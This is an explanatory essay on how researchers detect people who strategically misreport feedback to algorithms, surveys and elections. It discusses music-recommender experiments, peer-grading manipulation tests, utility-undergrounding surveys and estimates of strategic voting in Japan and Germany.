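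Comparing the groups' average answers could still miss the effect. If half the employees want 40 and half want 60, and they exaggerate to 30 and 70 when their answers count, the average is 50 either way and only the spread changes. A researcher therefore has to work out in advance which feature of the reports a strategic person would change.

To test their model of forward-looking users, Cen and colleagues varied both what people believed about the algorithm and whether they expected later recommendations.

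### The music-player experiment

Cen and colleagues built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking, skipping and restarting songs, and recruited 750 people online to use it. They excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extremely unusual, leaving 657. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions. The first was a warm-up, in which everyone used the player as they would a service like Spotify.

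At the start, a randomly chosen half of the participants heard that an algorithm would learn their taste and recommend songs to them at the end. The other half heard that the study was about what music people in general like, with no mention of recommendations. Before the second session, each participant also got one of three messages. One said that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another said that it would give more weight to how long people listened to each song. The third gave no information about how the algorithm learned and again asked people to behave as they would on Spotify.

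The player drew songs at random from a bank of 196, regardless of what participants did. On a real platform, someone who presses "like" more often soon gets different songs, and may then behave differently because of those songs. Random selection prevents this feedback loop, so any difference between the groups must come from what Cen and colleagues told them.

The table shows how behaviour in the second session differed between groups.

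| Measure | Told that likes count more, compared with no information | Told that listening time counts more, compared with no information | Expecting recommendations, compared with not expecting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | 2.9 more | 3.0 fewer | 3.6 more |
| Skips within five seconds | No clear difference | No clear difference | 3.0 more |
| Other clicks on the player | No clear difference | No clear difference | 6.9 more |
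| Average listening time per song | No clear difference | No clear difference | About a fifth shorter |
| Variation in listening time | Perhaps smaller | Perhaps larger | About a quarter smaller |

Participants who thought likes counted more rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time counted more. Cen and colleagues put the ratio at 1.9 in their abstract, although these averages imply about 1.8. Either way, the effect is large for a change of a few words. People who expected recommendations also moved through the songs faster and rated more of them. They seem to have given up some of the pleasure of listening to teach the algorithm what they like, as a forward-looking user would.

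This is strategization, but not necessarily misreporting. Cen and colleagues counted likes and dislikes together, so the whole increase could be honest ratings that people wouldn't otherwise have bothered to give. To find misreporting, a researcher would also need to know what people thought of the songs. Because the songs were random, one could compare the share of thumbs-up for the same song between groups. If that share were much higher among people who expected recommendations, some of their ratings would probably be false.

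People can mislead a platform even when they strategize honestly. Cen and colleagues give the example of a new algorithm whose recommendations people like less than the old ones, so they click "like" more often to steer it towards something better. The platform may conclude from the extra clicks that people prefer the new recommendations.

### Did participants just do what the researchers expected?

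People in experiments sometimes guess what the researchers want and do it. Someone who reads that an algorithm pays attention to likes may take this as a request to press the like button. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why this doesn't explain their results.

- Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, so it was hard to guess that others saw a different one. The descriptions also didn't mention clicks on the rest of the player, yet people who expected recommendations clicked on it more.
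- The message about listening time didn't mention likes, but people who read it gave fewer of them.
- Participants under 35 who expected recommendations made 5.6 more fast skips than those who didn't expect any, while for older participants the difference was only 1.3. A wish to please the researchers gives no obvious reason for this.

The second reason is the weakest, because a participant who wanted to please could also infer that likes now mattered less. The evidence from the expected recommendations is stronger, but a study that ends with personal recommendations may just be more interesting, and an interested person might click on more things without acting strategically.

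One result doesn't fit the model of forward-looking users. The message about how the algorithm learns affected people who expected no recommendations about as much as those who expected them, and the estimates are precise enough that it probably had some effect on the first group. If people adapted to the algorithm only to get better recommendations, the message should have mattered little to that group. The result surprised Cen and colleagues, who suggest that people bring habits from real platforms, where they assume that pressing "like" is the best way to shape what they see next.

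Participants' own accounts support the idea that many people strategize. In a survey after the experiment, 53% said they had probably or definitely changed their behaviour between sessions. Compared with those who got no information, the share was 23 percentage points higher among those who had read that likes counted more, and 16 points higher among those who had read about listening time. But people who didn't report a change also adjusted their likes, so some may have done it without noticing.

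Cen and colleagues also asked whether people try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them in everyday life. About 47% clearly described strategizing, 28% described none, and the other answers were ambiguous. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% is the average across sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Some answers described real misreporting. One participant gave a "like" to videos they disliked and a "dislike" to videos they enjoyed, and left the room while videos played, so that YouTube wouldn't keep showing them the same things.

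Expecting recommendations also had a larger effect on frequent Spotify users, who gave 4.7 more likes and dislikes, than on infrequent users, who gave 1.5 more. This fits the idea that people strategize more when they care more about the outcome. However, the experiment compares averages, so it can't show how many people strategized. Music recommendations also have lower stakes than, for example, a marketplace where people look for work.

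### When chance varies the incentive

Even when an organiser can't change the rules, people may already have different incentives by chance. In some courses, students rank each other's work and the rankings determine their grades. A student can improve her own grade by ranking her closest competitors low, and who those competitors are depends on how good her own work is. In *Catch Me if I Can*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) use this to test the null hypothesis that a reviewer's ranking of other people's work doesn't depend on her own work.

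Suppose five colleagues each write a proposal, and each ranks three of the others' proposals. A first place adds one point, a second place two and a third place three. The proposal with the fewest points wins, and proposals with equal points share a place. Maria's and Anna's proposals have six points each, and Maria doesn't rank Anna's. She has to rank the proposals by Tom, Ines and Sam, which have three, four and five points from their other reviewers.

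If Maria honestly ranks them in that order, they get four, six and eight points. Only Tom's proposal beats hers, so she comes second. If she reverses the order, all three tie for first place with six points. Over the six possible orders, her average place is second.

For each reviewer, Stelmakh and colleagues take the place her work gets with her actual ranking and subtract the average place it would get if she ranked at random. For Maria, the difference is 2 − 2 = 0 if she is honest and 1 − 2 = −1 if she reverses the order. They then add up these differences for all reviewers. An honest ranking can help or hurt the reviewer who made it by luck, but a strongly negative total means that many reviewers' rankings helped their own work.

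To find out whether the total is unusually low, they recalculate it many times with the authors shuffled, for example by pretending that Maria wrote Anna's proposal. They never assign anyone a proposal she ranked. If reviewers ignore their own work, shuffling should make no systematic difference, so the real total should fall among the lowest 5% of the shuffled totals no more than about 5% of the time. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the real total is that low. Stelmakh and colleagues prove that the probability of a false alarm is then at most 5%, whatever rule turns the rankings into a final order.

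The guarantee depends on two assumptions. Work must be assigned to reviewers at random, apart from ruling out conflicts of interest, and honest reviewers' errors and personal opinions must be unrelated to their own work. The second assumption is easier to doubt. Suppose a student believes that a good essay needs statistics. She uses them in her own essay and honestly ranks essays without them lower. Her ranking is then related to her own work even though she isn't manipulating anything, and if many students are like her, the test might give a false alarm. Stelmakh and colleagues simulated a different violation, in which people who produce better work also review more accurately, and the false alarm rate stayed within the limit.

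### How often the test finds manipulation

To measure how well the test detects manipulation, Stelmakh and colleagues needed people who were certainly manipulating. They asked 55 students in a graduate AI course to play a game with 20 positions, each worth a value from 1 to 20. Players knew their own value, saw the values of four competitors and had to rank those four. The researchers told players to misrank these competitors in whatever way would improve their own final place. Players faced honest bots in the first four rounds and each other in the fifth.

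Manipulating well takes practice. In the first round, half the players whose strategy was clear reversed the true order, which does not help on average. By the fourth round, 96% of them were putting their closest competitors at the bottom, which does help.

The test can use additional impartial rankings, such as an instructor's, to estimate what each player's ranking would have achieved if everyone else had been honest. The table shows how often the test detected manipulation with and without the impartial rankings.

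| Round | Opponents | With impartial rankings | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest bots | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | Honest bots | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | Honest bots | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | Honest bots | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | Other students | 9% | 8% |

Without impartial rankings, the test did worse in rounds two and four than rejecting at random 5% of the time. It can detect only successful manipulation, with success measured using the other players' rankings. Since those players were manipulating too, a lie that would have worked against honest opponents often appeared to have no effect. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the low detection rates in round five to an unlucky assignment of competitors. In simulations with many different assignments, the test with impartial rankings detected that round's strategies much more often.

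A course that passes this test may therefore still have many students who manipulate badly, or whose lies cancel out. A failed test is more informative, but it applies to the group and doesn't identify the students responsible. If the course runs every year, the organiser can combine several years' results to detect weaker manipulation.

### When strategy appears where there is none

In most real settings, incentives differ for reasons other than chance, as they do between electoral systems. Where the candidate with the most votes wins a district's only seat, a vote for a small party rarely affects the result, so the party's supporters have a reason to vote for someone else. They usually have less reason to switch under proportional representation, where a party's share of the seats follows its share of the votes. But surveys suggest that voters abandon small parties to a similar degree under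 both systems.

Eggers, Li and Rubenson (2026), in *Strategic voting or confounding?*, argue that this surprising result comes from a flaw in the method. Researchers compare people who like a popular party with people who like an unpopular one, and attribute the difference in how loyally they vote to strategy. But popularity isn't randomly assigned. A party may be small because even the people who like it don't like it very much, and such people would often vote for another party whatever the voting system.

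Eggers and colleagues checked the method with a *placebo test*, which applies it to an outcome that strategy shouldn't affect. They used party identification, the party a person feels attached to. Feeling attached to a larger party doesn't help it win a seat, so people have no strategic reason to feel that way. Yet the same apparently strategic pattern appeared. A more rigorous version reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

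Suppose people who like a small party are 10 percentage points more likely to vote for another party than people who like a large one. If they are also 8 points more likely to identify with another party, most of the difference in votes may not be strategic. But we can't assume the remaining 2 points are strategic, because a weak attachment may affect votes more or less than it affects identification. Identification may also be an imperfect placebo, because someone who votes for a party strategically for years may come to feel attached to it.

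Some researchers count whatever they can't otherwise explain as strategy, which makes their studies especially vulnerable to this problem. Blais and Gschwend (2010) had no data on what voters expected to happen in the election. They removed the most important non-strategic reason for deserting one's preferred party and assumed that the remaining desertion was mostly strategic. Any other reason they didn't measure therefore also counts as strategy.

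A company that compared teams of different sizes would have a similar problem. If it averages the answers within each team, people in large teams have to exaggerate more to influence the result, so their extreme answers might look like strategy. But large teams may also have longer meetings and really want more detail. As a placebo, the company could ask for a rating of something it decides without consulting anyone, such as the brand of coffee in the kitchen. If people in large teams also rate the coffee more extremely, team size probably affects how people use the scale.

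A randomised experiment can also usefully include a placebo question, one that employees have no incentive to misreport, such as how they rate the coffee. If telling employees that their answers won't count also changes their coffee ratings, the announcement has changed their mood or how carefully they answer, as well as their incentive.

### Rounds that do not count

A system that asks for feedback every month can turn the incentive to misreport on and off for the same people. It could pick one month at random for each employee and tell her, before she answers, that it won't use that month's answer. Strategic employees should then answer honestly, while honest ones should answer as usual. Because different people get the announcement in different months, a busy season that affects everyone's taste won't look like an effect of the announcement.

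The answer must have no effect at all, because a small effect may leave the incentive to misreport intact. Suppose the company says there is a one-in-ten chance it will use the answers. Ines's best report is the same as if the company were certain to use them, since her report matters only if the company uses it. Giving her answer less weight in the average may even increase the misreporting, because she then has to exaggerate more to move the result by the same amount. In practice, people may not bother to misreport when so little depends on it, but a researcher can't rely on that.

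People also have to believe the announcement. If the company says a round won't count and then uses the answers, employees will have little reason to believe it next time.

Even people who believe the announcement may answer carelessly because nothing depends on their answer. The company can check for this by asking some questions twice in the same round and comparing how often people contradict themselves when the round counts and when it doesn't. Or it could avoid the problem by changing the rule for combining answers. It would tell one randomly chosen set of teams that it will use the average of this month's answers, and another that it will use the median. Everyone's answer can then affect the result, so everyone has a reason to take care. But people can bring the setting closer to their wish by exaggerating only under the average. If people exaggerate less under the median, the extra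 exaggeration under the average was probably strategic. This works only if people understand the difference between the two rules.

Such announcements could be tested on "digital twins", AI models that imitate particular people, but the twins might not reproduce exaggeration. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) examines whether twins describe the same strategic behaviour towards recommenders as the people they imitate. In its separate study on targeted advertising, the twins' ratings had similar averages to people's but stayed closer to the middle of the scale. Exaggeration can change the spread of answers without changing their average, so similar averages don't show that the twins would reproduce it.

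### Telling people how their answers will be used

Researchers can also randomly choose which participants learn how the system will use their answers. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything.

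In Treiman and colleagues' first experiment, 213 participants each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6. The researchers told 110 of them that their responses would train an AI that they would meet in a later session. These participants rejected more of the offers below $4 than the others did, but the two groups did not clearly differ on the fairer offers. Turning down $3 cost participants at most 15 cents, because their bonus was only 5% of what they won in one randomly chosen round.

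Participants may have rejected more unfair offers strategically, to get better offers from the AI later. But in a second experiment, some participants also rejected more unfair offers after learning that only other people would face the AI they were training, so they had a reason to change their behaviour even without a personal benefit.

Users of online platforms give similar accounts. In a survey for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), most participants said they had tried to shape their own recommendations, and 32 said they had tried to influence what other people see. One had ignored a post, hoping the algorithm would show it to fewer people. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes research on TikTok users who changed what they followed and shared, partly to stop the platform from suppressing content about marginalised groups in other people's feeds.

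This may help explain the puzzling result of the music-player experiment. The participants who didn't expect recommendations still believed that their behaviour would show what music people like. Some may have wanted their favourite songs to do well, and so had a reason to use whichever signal the algorithm used. A researcher who wants to remove the incentive completely therefore has to tell participants that their answers won't affect them or anyone else.

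People who adapt to a system also don't always calculate what would benefit them. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) had participants train an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session, including some of their own. Participants could have made the most money by accepting low offers, which would have earned them something at once and taught the AI to accept their own low offers later. They rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that participants relied more on intuition than on calculation. A test that looks only for the most profitable lie would miss this kind of influence.

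### An announced last round

On a film or music service, a strategic user has no reason to misreport in the last round. A platform could create such a round by telling randomly chosen users, just before a session, that it will delete their history afterwards. If these users then like more cat videos than users who didn't get the message, they had probably been withholding likes to protect their feeds.

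The comparison group is needed because a person's taste could also change in the last round. With random assignment, tastes should change by about the same amount in both groups.

If users know months in advance when their history will be deleted, they have less and less reason to protect their feeds as the date approaches, so the last session may look much like the one before it. People may also behave differently at the end for reasons unrelated to strategy, such as being tired of giving feedback or giving a generous final rating out of gratitude.

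Announcing the last round doesn't remove the incentive to misreport for someone like Ines, because her answer also affects the current setting. To remove it, the company would need a round in which answers don't affect the setting.

### Do reports revert when the incentive ends?

If people exaggerated because their answers counted, their reports should return to their earlier level when the answers stop counting. Suppose a company tests this in a department where everyone has a reason to exaggerate upwards. For the first few months, nobody's answers count. Then the company tells a random half of the employees that their answers will determine the length of their summaries, and later tells them that their answers no longer count. The average answers are as follows.

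| Group | Before | While one group's answers count | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers count for a time | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| Answers never count | 50 | 55 | 60 |

The second group shows that everyone's wish for detail was growing anyway. The incentive added 25 points while it lasted, and 20 of those disappeared when it ended. This suggests that those 20 points were strategic, as long as the announcements didn't also change how carefully people answered. The first group alone might suggest that only half of its 30-point rise was exaggeration, because 15 points disappeared afterwards.

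The remaining 5 points are harder to interpret. Months of longer summaries may have changed what people want, or people may have got used to giving high answers. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found that strategic behaviour can continue after the reason for it has gone. In five experiments (each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*), people again changed their responses in the ultimatum game to teach an AI to be fair. Those who had trained an AI continued to behave differently when they played again, knowing that their responses would no longer train one.

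Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. It could also be a real change of preference, since a person who has spent a session turning down unfair offers may come to care more about fairness. It is hard to tell the two apart by having people play the game once more. A researcher could wait several weeks or ask people to explain each decision before they make it, which might weaken a habit more than a preference. Without such a test, a report that reverts is fairly good evidence of strategy, but there is only weak evidence of a real change in preference when it doesn't.

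Reports may also fail to revert because the system has changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary content-moderation campaign meant to promote social good. People behaved differently during the campaign, and the recommender learned from their behaviour. It then showed them a different mix of content, and they remained more engaged after the campaign ended. Someone looking only at engagement could easily have concluded that the campaign had permanently changed people's tastes.

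A researcher can prevent this by stopping the system from learning during the experiment, or by choosing the content at random, as Cen and colleagues did with their songs. If neither is possible, both groups should at least rate the same new material once the incentive has ended. Any remaining difference can't come from what the system is currently showing them, but it may come from what it showed them before.

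## Can a model estimate how many people are learning and how many are strategic?

When a researcher can't change people's incentives, perhaps because she has only answers they gave years ago, she can still work out how an honest person, a strategist and someone discovering their own preferences would each answer the same questions. She can then look for the mixture of the three that best reproduces the data. This approach uses a structural model, whose parameters represent people's preferences, beliefs and decision rules.

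McNair, Hensher and Bennett (2011), in *Modelling heterogeneity in response behaviour towards a sequence of discrete choice questions*, built such a model from a 2009 survey that asked homeowners in the Australian Capital Territory about replacing their suburbs' overhead electricity and telephone wires with underground ones. Each homeowner answered four questions in a row and couldn't go back. In one version, with 292 respondents, every question offered a choice between keeping the overhead wires at no cost and paying a one-off price for underground ones. In the other, with 290 respondents, there were two underground options to choose from. Prices ranged from A$1,000 to A$16,000, and the options also differed in the expected number and length of power cuts.

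The options were much alike except in price. A homeowner might agree to pay A$4,000 and then be offered nearly the same thing for A$6,000. If she refuses, she may be trying to get the cheaper deal, or the first price may have given her an idea of what such a project is worth. Earlier studies had mostly asked which explanation fits respondents as a whole. McNair and colleagues allowed for the possibility that each fits some respondents.

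### Three ways of answering

The model gives each underground option a value:

*value = benefit of underground wires − burden of the price + effect of any change in power cuts*

The model sets the value of keeping the overhead wires to zero. A random term covers everything else that affects a choice, so the model predicts the probability of each choice. McNair and colleagues define three classes of respondent, who use this value differently.

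Honest respondents with stable preferences compare the value of the current offer with zero and ignore earlier questions.

Learners do the same, but the prices they have seen affect what they think underground wires are worth. For them, the model adds

*g × (average price seen so far − average price in the whole survey)*

The average includes the price in the current question. If *g* is positive, high prices make underground wires seem more valuable and low prices make them seem less so.

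Strategists compare the current offer with the most expensive one they have already accepted. They also consider how likely the project is to go ahead, on the assumption that the electricity company is keener to proceed if people seem willing to pay more:

*accepting = chance of the project if she accepts × value of the new offer*

*refusing = chance of the project if she refuses × value of the dearest offer accepted earlier*

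In both lines, the chance is the highest price she has accepted divided by the highest price she has seen. If she accepts the new offer, its price counts as accepted too. A strategist who hasn't accepted anything yet gets zero from refusing, just like an honest person.

Learners therefore respond to prices they have seen and strategists to prices they have accepted, which allows the model to separate them. McNair and colleagues also assume that the benefit of underground wires and the burden of the price are the same in all three classes, so that people end up in different classes because of how they answer, not what they like.

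### Two questions in a row

Suppose underground wires are worth A$6,400 to a homeowner before the survey influences her. To keep the arithmetic simple, we leave out power cuts and random error and subtract the price itself from this figure, although the actual model uses the logarithm of the price. If she is a learner, her valuation rises by A$500 for every A$1,000 that the average price she has seen is above the survey average of A$6,000, and falls at the same rate when it is below.

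The first question offers underground wires for A$4,000. She accepts in any case, because even a learner still values them at A$5,400. The second question offers them for A$6,000.

- If she is honest, she accepts, because she gains A$400.
- If she is a learner, the average price she has seen is now A$5,000. This puts her valuation at A$5,900, so she refuses.
- If she is a strategist, accepting makes the project certain and gains her A$400. Refusing leaves a chance of 4,000/6,000, or two thirds, of gaining A$2,400, which is worth A$1,600 on average. She refuses.

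The learner and the strategist have given the same answers, but their answers would differ if the survey had started at A$12,000 and then offered A$8,000. All three types would refuse the first price. The honest homeowner and the strategist would also refuse the second because it is more than the wires are worth to them, even though the strategist has no cheaper offer to hold out for. The learner would accept it because she has now seen an average price of A$10,000, which raises her valuation to A$8,400.

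| Way of answering | A$4,000, then A$6,000 | A$12,000, then A$8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes, yes | No, no |
| Learner | Yes, no | No, yes |
| Strategist | Yes, no | No, no |

No homeowner answers both pairs of questions, but each pair can go to a different group. Suppose 100 homeowners get the first pair and another 100 get the second. In the second group, 41 accept the A$8,000 offer, so 41% are learners. In the first group, 73 refuse the A$6,000 offer. These are the learners and the strategists, so 32% (73 minus 41) are strategists and the remaining 27% are honest.

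A strategist still accepts some offers. If the second price is A$2,000, she accepts it, because she has already accepted the highest price she has seen and loses nothing by taking a better offer. She would also accept A$6,000 after A$4,000 if underground wires were worth more than A$10,000 to her, the sum of the two prices. Economists call this weak strategic misrepresentation. In the strong version, a person never accepts a price if an earlier question offered something similar for less.

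Real answers contain random error, so the estimation uses probabilities. For each homeowner, a computer calculates how probable her four answers would be under each rule, then averages the three probabilities, weighted by each class's share of homeowners. For example, if the probabilities were 5%, 10% and 20%, the weighted average with the shares of 27%, 41% and 32% would be about 12%. The computer then searches for the shares and tastes that make everyone's answers as probable as possible.

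### Results from the survey

McNair and colleagues first removed everyone who had chosen the overhead wires all four times. This was 30% of respondents in the version with one underground option and 24% in the version with two, which left 200 and 218 people. Someone who places little enough value on underground wires would refuse them every time under all three rules, so her answers don't show which rule she follows. The table gives the estimated shares, with rough 95% ranges calculated from the published t-values.

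| Way of answering | One underground option | Two underground options |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with stable preferences | 27% (4–50%) | 13% (0–78%) |
| Learner | 41% (23–59%) | 42% (3–81%) |
| Strategist | 32% (10–54%) | 45% (7–83%) |

Honest respondents are the smallest class in both versions, but the ranges are very wide. With two options, the data are compatible with anything from no honest respondents to a large majority. Chance could explain the differences in shares between the two versions, so the rise from 32% to 45% isn't evidence that a longer list of options encourages strategy.

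The shares also leave out the people whom McNair and colleagues removed. In the version with one underground option, strategists make up 32% of the remaining 70%, or about 22% of all respondents. If everyone in the removed 30% was also a strategist, the figure would be 52%. So even without statistical error, the survey could only show that strategists make up between 22% and 52% of all respondents.

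The evidence that the order of the questions mattered is stronger. McNair and colleagues shuffled each person's four questions and answers into a random order and estimated the model again. The estimated shares of learners and strategists were then no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Shuffling kept every answer with the same person and the same price, so it shouldn't have mattered if the model had only been picking up differences in taste. The original model also fitted better than one that treats everybody as honest, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

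Separating the classes made no clear difference to the average valuation of underground wires. We might expect it to rise, since strategists refuse offers they would be happy to pay for. The estimates rose for some prices, but the overall difference was well within the margin of error in both versions. Correcting for learning had little effect because the average price in the survey, about A$6,300, happened to be close to what people were willing to pay. McNair, Bennett and Hensher (2010) put average willingness to pay in Canberra at at least A$6,838 per household. A company that wanted only this average could have done without the three classes, but couldn't have known that in advance.

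### When a comparison uses only the prices people saw

Scheufele and Bennett (2010), in *Ordering effects and strategic response in discrete choice experiments*, show what happens when an analysis doesn't separate the prices people have seen from the prices they have accepted. They asked people in Sydney about preserving a coastal wilderness. Each person chose four times between an option that cost nothing and one that cost between $50 and $300, for a total of 5,932 choices. The order of the questions varied. They sorted the questions by whether the price was the first a person had seen, the lowest so far, the highest so far or somewhere in between.

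When the paid option protected the whole area and let visitors in, 76% accepted it when its price was the lowest so far and 44% when its price was the highest so far. Part of this gap comes from the price itself rather than the order of the offers, because the highest price so far is usually a high one. But in a model that controlled for price, people were still less likely to accept an offer at the highest price so far.

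Valuations fell sharply after the first question too. People seemed willing to pay $6.20 for a given amount of extra land in the first question and between $1.87 and $2.75 in the other three. Strong strategic misrepresentation can't be the whole explanation. A strong strategist would have refused every offer at the highest price so far, but people accepted 20% to 51% of them, depending on what the offer included.

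That leaves weak strategy and value learning. Someone who has seen a price of $50 may refuse $200 because she hopes to pay $50, or because she now thinks a nature reserve is worth about $50. Scheufele and Bennett say their tests couldn't separate the two. They recorded which prices people had seen but didn't test separately for the effect of prices people had accepted, and a low price seen earlier has the same effect on both types.

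The timing of changes in people's answers doesn't help separate learning from strategy either. Scheufele and Bennett suspected that people notice they can answer strategically only after a question or two, which they call *strategic learning*. Respondents would then start honestly and become strategic, just as learners start with vague preferences and form clearer ones. Answers also showed weak signs of becoming less random after the first question, as they would if people were getting used to the task. Getting used to the task is a third kind of learning, which changes neither a person's preferences nor her willingness to reveal them.

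### How much the shares depend on the assumptions

McNair and colleagues can separate learners from strategists because they fix the three rules in advance. Magnac and Thesmar showed for models with hidden types that many different mixtures fit such data if the types may behave in almost any way. We therefore need to know how much the estimated shares would change under other reasonable rules.

The model assumes equal tastes, meaning that valuations differ only by income, age and random error. In the two groups of 100 homeowners, everyone valued underground wires at A$6,400. Suppose instead that ten of the 41 people who accepted A$8,000 are honest and would have paid that much anyway, and that 15 of the 73 who refused A$6,000 are honest and never thought the wires were worth that much. The same answers would then imply 31% learners, 27% strategists and 42% honest people, with the honest share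 up 15 percentage points.

McNair and colleagues had a good reason for the assumption. If strategists could have their own tastes, a group of people who just dislike high prices might be mistaken for strategists. The shuffling test also suggests that differences in taste didn't create the two classes. But such differences could have made either class look larger or smaller than it was, and McNair and colleagues say the model needs further work to allow for them.

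The formula for the chance that the project goes ahead is another assumption. In the example, a strategist who has accepted A$4,000 thinks that refusing A$6,000 reduces this chance to two thirds. If she thought refusing reduced it only to 90%, she would refuse unless underground wires were worth more than A$24,000 to her, rather than A$10,000. Strategists would then refuse more often, so the model would need fewer of them to explain the same number of refusals. McNair and colleagues accept that respondents are unlikely to make such precise calculations and that their reasoning may vary.

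More seriously, people in the "strategic" class may not be strategic. A learner might pay attention to low prices and ignore high ones. After prices of A$4,000 and A$6,000, her valuation falls to A$5,900 and she refuses. After A$12,000 and A$8,000, it stays at A$6,400 and she refuses again. A strategist would give the same answers. In an earlier analysis of the Canberra survey, McNair and his co-authors had found that either weak strategy or this lopsided learning could explain the responses.

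A person may also treat an offer she has accepted as her new point of reference. After accepting A$4,000, she experiences A$6,000 as a loss of A$2,000 and refuses it, without trying to influence the company. The economist J. R. DeShazo proposed this kind of explanation in 2002, and McNair and colleagues note that it makes the same two main predictions as weak strategic misrepresentation. It is therefore safer to say only that the answers of the 32% depended on offers they had already accepted. To test whether they were strategic, a researcher could tell a random half of respondents that the company has already set the price. Strategists would then have no reason to protect a cheaper offer, while people with a new point of reference would still refuse the more expensive one.

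The list of classes also matters, because the shares have to add up to 100%. A respondent who is tired, or who stops believing the survey when the price changes, has to go into whichever class fits her answers best, even if none fits well. Adding more classes may not solve this. When McNair and colleagues included several similar strategies, some had an estimated share of zero, and they doubted that these results were stable. They also used the same answers to choose between some of the possible formulas. For example, they gave equal weight to every price a learner has seen because this fitted better than giving recent prices more. The ranges in the table don't include the uncertainty from these choices, so the real uncertainty is greater.

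### Strategic voters who vote honestly

Even with a correct estimate of the share of strategists, we wouldn't know how many answers are false. In McNair and colleagues' model, a strategist misreports only when it helps her. She answers the first question honestly and accepts any later offer that is cheaper than one she has already accepted.

*Inferring Strategic Voting* (Kawai and Watanabe, 2013) makes the same distinction for elections. A strategic voter considers the situations in which her vote could decide the result. If her favourite is one of the two leading candidates, she will normally vote the same way as a sincere voter. The paper calls a vote for anyone other than one's favourite *misaligned*. Using data from a Japanese general election, it estimates that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% cast a misaligned vote. Earlier estimates of "strategic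 voting" were much lower, from 3% to 17%, because those studies had mostly measured misaligned votes.

The large gap between the two figures is plausible because the two biggest parties won 88% of the votes in the districts studied, so most people's favourite probably had a chance of winning. Many races were close, though, so misaligned votes could still change who won. An earlier version of the paper, Kawai and Watanabe's *Inferring Strategic Voting* (2010), estimates that the largest party would have lost between 20 and 45 of the 175 seats studied if everyone had voted sincerely.

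The more useful figure depends on the question. The share of misaligned votes describes one election under one set of rules, while the share of strategic voters is meant to describe the voters and help predict what they would do under other rules. If Maria's office replaced the average with the median, misreporting might disappear even though just as many people were strategic.

### How the Japanese data identify each figure

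Ballots are secret, so Kawai and Watanabe had only vote totals. In the 2010 version, the totals came from the 2005 election and covered an average of about nine municipalities in each of the 175 districts. They first estimate what different kinds of people prefer by comparing municipalities within a district, where everyone chooses between the same candidates. If a municipality with more people over 65 votes more for one party, older people probably like that party more.

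How much more older people prefer the party depends on whom voters believe can win, and nobody observed those beliefs. If strategic voters think the party's candidate has no chance, only sincere voters will vote for that candidate, so older people must prefer the party more strongly to produce the same difference in votes. Kawai and Watanabe assume that everyone in a district has the same beliefs, that voters think a close race between candidates who get more votes is at least as likely as one between candidates who get fewer, and that nobody votes for their least favourite candidate. These assumptions leave a range of possible preferences.

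The second step compares similar municipalities in different districts. Suppose half the voters in each of two towns prefer the liberal candidate. The liberal can win in the first town's district and gets 50% of that town's votes. The liberal has no chance in the second town's district and gets only 20% of that town's votes. If every strategic supporter in the second town deserted, then 30 of every 50 supporters, or 60%, are strategic. But some strategic voters may stay with the liberal because they dislike the other candidates almost equally. If only three quarters of them desert, then 40 of every 50 supporters, or 80%, must be strategic. Since nobody knows the voters' beliefs, the data give only a range for the share who are strategic.

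Kawai and Watanabe estimate misaligned votes by simulating the result if everyone had voted sincerely and comparing it with the actual result. In the 2010 version of their paper, they explain why this also gives a range. Suppose that, compared with sincere voting, candidate A loses 4 percentage points, B gains 3 and C gains 1. At least 4% of voters must have voted for someone other than their favourite. But the total could be 7%, if 4% moved from A to C and another 3% moved from C to B.

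The estimates depend on the assumption that people with similar incomes, ages and education have similar preferences wherever they live, apart from random local differences. If only 40% of the second town's voters really prefer the liberal, the lowest possible share of strategic voters falls from 60% to 50%. Kawai and Watanabe acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate these local differences from strategy without restricting how the differences vary. The placebo test by Eggers and colleagues is a reason to take this problem seriously, because it found a pattern that looked strategic where strategy could play no role.

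In the 2010 version, the range for strategic voters was also only 75.3% to 80.3%, and the range for misaligned votes was 2.4% to 5.5%. Xie's slides on the 2011 version, *Inferring Strategic Voting*, show that the model had been changed to let the share of strategic voters depend on how close forecasters expected a race to be. The final range for strategic voters is about four times as wide as the 2010 range, which suggests that the earlier estimate was less precise than it looked. It is not entirely clear whether the final 1.4% to 4.2% refers to all voters or only to strategic ones. The abstract suggests only strategic ones, but the 2010 abstract used the same wording for a figure that was calculated for all voters in the paper itself.

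*On the Extent of Strategic Voting* (Spenkuch, 2012) relies less on demographics because Germans cast two votes at once, one for a party list and one for a local candidate. The list vote mostly determines how many seats each party gets, so nearly everyone has a reason to cast it honestly. The candidate vote is wasted if the candidate has no chance of winning. Suppose the party of a candidate with no chance gets 10 percentage points more of the list vote in one precinct than in another. If the candidate gets 7 points more of the candidate vote there, about 70% of the party's supporters are sincere and 30% are strategic.

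Spenkuch estimates the strategic share at about 30%, with 5.8% of all voters casting a misaligned vote. He cautions against a direct comparison with Japan, but adds that the German votes rule out a strategic share above 50%. The Japanese figure therefore may not apply to voters elsewhere, let alone to people who rate meeting summaries.

### What a model of feedback would need

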